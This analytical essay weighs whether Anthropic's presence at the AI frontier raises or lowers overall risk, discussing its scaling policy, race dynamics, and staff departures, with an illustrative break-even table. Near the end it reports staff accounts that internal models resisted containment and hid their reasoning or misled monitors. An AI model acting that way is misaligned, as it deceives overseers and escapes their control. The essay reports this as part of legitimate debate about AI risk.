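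This is decent evidence that progress depended on particular people, but most of it concerns the founders' time at OpenAI. GPT-3 was already on the market when they left, and OpenAI, not Anthropic, released ChatGPT. Even if the founders helped start the race, they could be right that it will now go on without them. The history casts more doubt on their judgement than on that claim, because Amodei expected to scale first and use the lead to make the models safe, but OpenAI commercialised GPT-3 anyway.

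Even if powerful AI was certain to arrive, companies and governments could still affect when. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Amodei himself now wants to change the pace. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. By the same reasoning, a company that brought those abilities forward by a year could do serious harm. The premise therefore has to be that AI would have come at about the same speed without Anthropic, and there is much less evidence for that.

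### What the research needs

Amodei's September essay supports the claim that safety research needs frontier models. He described current models as a gold mine of insight into what goes wrong. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 to study the dangers of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The comparison raises a problem for Anthropic's 2023 argument that it had to be at the frontier partly because safety research required it. If researchers could learn so little about the most serious dangers from the models of the time, the research was a weaker reason to compete than Anthropic made it sound. Amodei could answer that a company must build its position before the useful models arrive. That is a reason to have been in the race early, but it means that the benefit to safety research was still to come.

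Researchers may also be able to study frontier models without working for a company that builds them. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. If every frontier company gave such access, safety researchers would have less need for a company of their own. But outsiders still need a company's permission, and no law required Anthropic to make this offer when it did.

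Ellen sees no safety breakthrough that could justify the speed-up he attributes to the founders. He complains that interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, still explains only small parts of models under artificial conditions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, points to a more modest success in making Claude resistant to requests for help with weapons, but he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

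### Norms that others copied

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best evidence of Anthropic's influence. After Anthropic published it, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks. Williams and Freund write that these frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

Anthropic was not solely responsible for other developers adopting safety policies. Karnofsky and METR pitched the idea to companies before he joined Anthropic. The British government also asked leading developers to set out their policies before its 2023 AI summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs soon afterwards. Some of these companies would probably have written something without Anthropic's example, but it was still useful because it showed that a company could adopt such a policy and stay in business. Karnofsky has found that lawmakers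 are much more willing to require what developers already do, because they worry about slowing the industry down.

The same caution limits what a voluntary norm can achieve. Karnofsky says that no law has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause in particular circumstances. Ellen thinks Anthropic made matters worse by setting the standard too low. He says the RSP encouraged governments to accept a company's own promises instead of requiring a regulator's approval before a new product can be sold, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. This would be a large harm only if governments had been ready to require approval. That seems doubtful, because California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which demanded far less.

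If companies follow Anthropic's example when it tightens its rules, they may also follow when it loosens them, as it did in February 2026 by dropping its pause commitment. Karnofsky thinks this would do little harm, because he does not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He hopes rivals will copy Anthropic's new Risk Reports, and that outsiders will compare them and embarrass companies that publish poor ones. He admits nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good report.

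He has also changed his mind about how companies influence one another. He used to expect them to compete over the wording of their policies. Now he expects committed employees at some companies to do good work, and other companies to match the parts that outsiders can see. If he is right, Anthropic's influence depends more on keeping its committed employees than on the wording of its policies.

In the new policy, Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is more effective and the cost is comparable. Such a promise spreads good practice once a company has gone first, as Anthropic did in 2023. If every company promised only this, each would wait for another to start.

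The laws built on these frameworks don't fully hold companies to the higher standard either, because SB 53 lets companies decide most of what their own frameworks require. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, so loosening the RSP did not automatically change what California can enforce, but Anthropic writes that document too.

### The cost of another competitor

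Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. A strong new company adds to this pressure whatever its intentions. If OpenAI holds a model back for three months of testing, it risks losing customers to Claude, and that risk grows as Claude improves. Anthropic's caution with its own models does not reduce this pressure on OpenAI.

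Karpf points out that Amodei, who warns of a race to the bottom, runs the company that is winning the race. Ellen gives earlier examples of Anthropic pushing ahead. In July 2023 it was the first to let users give a model about 75,000 words at once, and in October 2024 it was the first to release an agent that could operate a computer's browser. He concedes that neither was a major advance and that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI, but he doesn't think being less reckless is good enough.

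Some people at OpenAI used to argue that moving quickly was safer. If development went slowly while chips kept improving, they reasoned, somebody could later scale up very suddenly, leaving society less time to adjust. Ellen replies that fast development itself increases the supply of chips, since Microsoft built data centres and Nvidia increased production to meet the demand. His objection weakens the argument but does not refute it, because chips would have improved somewhat anyway.

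Competing at the frontier also takes a lot of money, and Amodei admitted in his Gulf memo that investors may gain influence. Ellen suspects that money affects which dangers the company talks about. Writing before Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, he said that it gave warnings about job losses, which also advertised its product to investors, but not about AI-assisted surveillance in the United States, which might have cost it government business. He was not very confident of this explanation, and Anthropic later lost a Pentagon contract partly because it objected to domestic surveillance. That is strong evidence against the idea that it never speaks up when it could lose business by doing so.

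Losing one contract is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead in AI. Carlsmith, who on balance defends the company, is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing good at a significant cost to its business, especially a crippling one.

### The break-even point

Nobody has published an analysis that shows whether Anthropic raises or lowers the total risk from AI. Its Risk Reports assess the dangers of its own models but do not measure how much its existence has sped up other AI developers. An example with invented numbers shows what a full analysis would need.

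Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and that the extra competition raises it to 22%. Anthropic's safety work and influence must then bring the risk back below 20% for the company to do more good than harm. It has to remove more than 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%, of the risk. In general,

break-even share = (risk added by competing) ÷ (original risk + risk added by competing).

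The table shows the final risk for different guesses, all of them invented. Anthropic lowers the total wherever the result is below 20%.

| Risk after the extra competition | Safety work removes 5% | Safety work removes 10% | Safety work removes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 19.95% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| 22% | 20.9% | 19.8% | 17.6% |
| 25% | 23.75% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

Whether Anthropic's presence lowers the risk depends on the proportion by which its competing raises the risk and the share of the risk its work removes. The original level of risk matters less than one might expect. If Anthropic's presence raised the risk by a tenth, its work would have to remove about 9% of the raised risk to offset the increase, whether the original risk was 2% or 40%. People who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree about Anthropic.

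Carlsmith felt worse about an imagined AI industry without Anthropic than one with it, but he cautioned that the comparison must also include what its employees would do instead. If their work elsewhere would have cut the original risk from 20% to 19%, Anthropic would have to cut the 22% risk by 3 percentage points, or nearly 14%, to break even.

Anthropic's case also depends heavily on its safety work reaching other companies. Suppose Anthropic's own models account for a quarter of the 22%, or 5.5 percentage points, and its safety work affects only them. That work would have to remove 2 ÷ 5.5, or 36%, of the danger from those models.

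Ellen and Karnofsky disagree most deeply about whether this kind of work can reduce the risk much. Ellen thinks nobody can control a sufficiently general AI well enough to keep it safe, so Anthropic's research removes almost none of the risk and any speed-up makes matters worse. Karnofsky rejects the idea that people must either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face near-certain disaster. He looks for the most risk reduction per unit of harm to the business, which makes sense only if partial improvements help. Amodei takes a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

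Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. These judgements are compatible, since a company can be dangerous and still leave the total danger lower than it would be without the company. One reader nevertheless thought his essay amounted to a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Carlsmith gave no numbers for Anthropic's effect, and he was about to start a job there.

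The critics don't offer a better accounting. Ellen describes his essay as a countercase, not a balanced analysis. Mikhail Samin collected much of the evidence against Anthropic to argue that it was untrustworthy. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that this word meant little without a standard, and that Samin hadn't made clear whether he was comparing Anthropic with other AI companies, companies in general or people. Ngo also thought that Samin paid too little attention to the possibility that Anthropic's leaders had changed their minds, and that readers couldn't always tell his evidence from his inferences. For example, to show that Anthropic cared as much about commercial success as OpenAI, Samin would need to compare things like staff numbers, computing power and executives' time.

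Samin replied that a blunt verdict on a complicated organisation can be accurate, and asked for specific errors. Another commenter said the company's motives didn't matter, because its record of broken commitments helps predict whether it will keep the next one. That is a good reason to collect the record, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic lowers the total risk. Ngo had about two thirds of his wealth in OpenAI shares, so he had no obvious financial reason to protect Anthropic.

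### What would the race argument rule out?

Anthropic used the same reasoning to defend seeking Gulf money and giving up its promise to pause. It argued that if it held back while others went ahead, it would lose its chance to do good, so it would hold back only if everyone did.

Critics sometimes answer that a company should behave as it wants all companies to behave. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. Carlsmith considered whether the AI race is like this and whether Anthropic should therefore set an example. He decided that the comparison fails because some competitors say they will push ahead whatever others do, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back.

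Anthropic's reasoning is sound but limited. It is more convincing if it also rules out some profitable conduct and, taken seriously, it rules out quite a lot.

This argument can excuse a company for keeping up with its rivals, but not for getting ahead and forcing them to catch up. Anthropic has released the best public model more than once, so it needs a further reason for leading. Karnofsky's reason is that the leader in a race is more credible than anyone else when it proposes a draw. That would justify leading only if the leader then makes the proposal. Amodei made one in September 2026, calling for democratic countries' AI companies to agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress.

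A company that says it can stop only under a binding rule has no excuse for weakening that rule. Williams and Freund argued that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong regulation than it was. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) conceded that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough" but said they had felt like all that was possible. The weak draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress later that year is hard to reconcile with what he said, but the tougher proposals he has made since fit it much better.

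The argument also does not excuse a company from restraint it can manage. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is between 16% and 23% of the one it would accept if every company had to wait. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which is weak evidence that investors did not think the wait would ruin the company. A careful company can evidently slow down alone to some extent, and the dispute is over how far.

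The claim that others won't refrain also needs regular checking. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. Their praise doesn't commit them to anything, and Benton warned that companies that restrained themselves together could face antitrust liability, a problem Amodei wants government help with. But if the leading American companies would all accept limits, Anthropic can't keep assuming that the others will refuse. The other companies could show that they are serious by letting in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do.

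Anthropic has not said when its argument for being in the race would stop applying. Karnofsky has a private document on when a unilateral pause might be right, and he may publish a version of it. Carlsmith thinks it might at some point be right for Anthropic to leave the race and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it shares freely, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Publishing its conditions for stopping, even if it later had to revise them, would help outsiders judge whether Anthropic would ever stop.

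### Whether to stay

The premise also relies on people inside Anthropic to notice if it is wrong, though their salaries, shares, friendships and pride in their work all give them reasons not to. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, described how he had played down colleagues' warnings for years, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing the work he loved. In an open letter on 8 October, he urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

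Bengio accepted that there are real reasons to stay at the AI companies, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the arguments that America must build advanced AI before China, or one company before the others, because he thought none of them was ready to build it safely.

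That is a good reply to a company that says it must win, but a weaker one to a safety researcher who fears that things would be worse without her. In the invented example, if enough safety staff left to halve the share of risk that Anthropic removes, from 10% to 5%, and everyone else stayed, the total risk would rise from 19.8% to 20.9%. The leavers' new work, or public alarm at their departure, would have to offset that increase. If the people who make the models more capable left instead, the company would add less risk. Samin aimed his appeal mainly at them. He asked people to think hard before taking jobs at Anthropic outside safety, and asked its employees to consider giving up work on general AI capabilities.

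Bengio's alternative is his non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it that month. He was recruiting for it in the same letter, so he is not a neutral adviser. Anthropic has raised about 700 times as much. If safety research needs frontier models, LawZero will struggle without the further billions Bengio hopes to raise.

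Incentives do not seem to have made Anthropic's staff complacent about the danger. Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the risks of what they were building but felt trapped, because they believed less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned days before Benton wrote, described an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Staff may, however, have come to underestimate their power to change the company's course.

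By November some staff were questioning that course. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

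The sources are anonymous, and Mills did not say how many worked at Anthropic, so the report can't show how common these views are there. In the reply she printed, an Anthropic spokesperson did not dispute them. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the spokesperson said. The spokesperson also said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson is right about internal models, and this is an argument against the compromise that some staff favour. A company that uses a dangerous model only for its own research could still lose control of it, and outsiders would learn less about it.

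In a 2023 essay, Anthropic promised to sound the alarm if such systems proved impossible to control, and Amodei has done something like that by calling for a slower pace. Mills's sources disagree about whether the control problem can be solved. Anthropic's decision to keep training, with delays, makes sense only if those who think it can are right.
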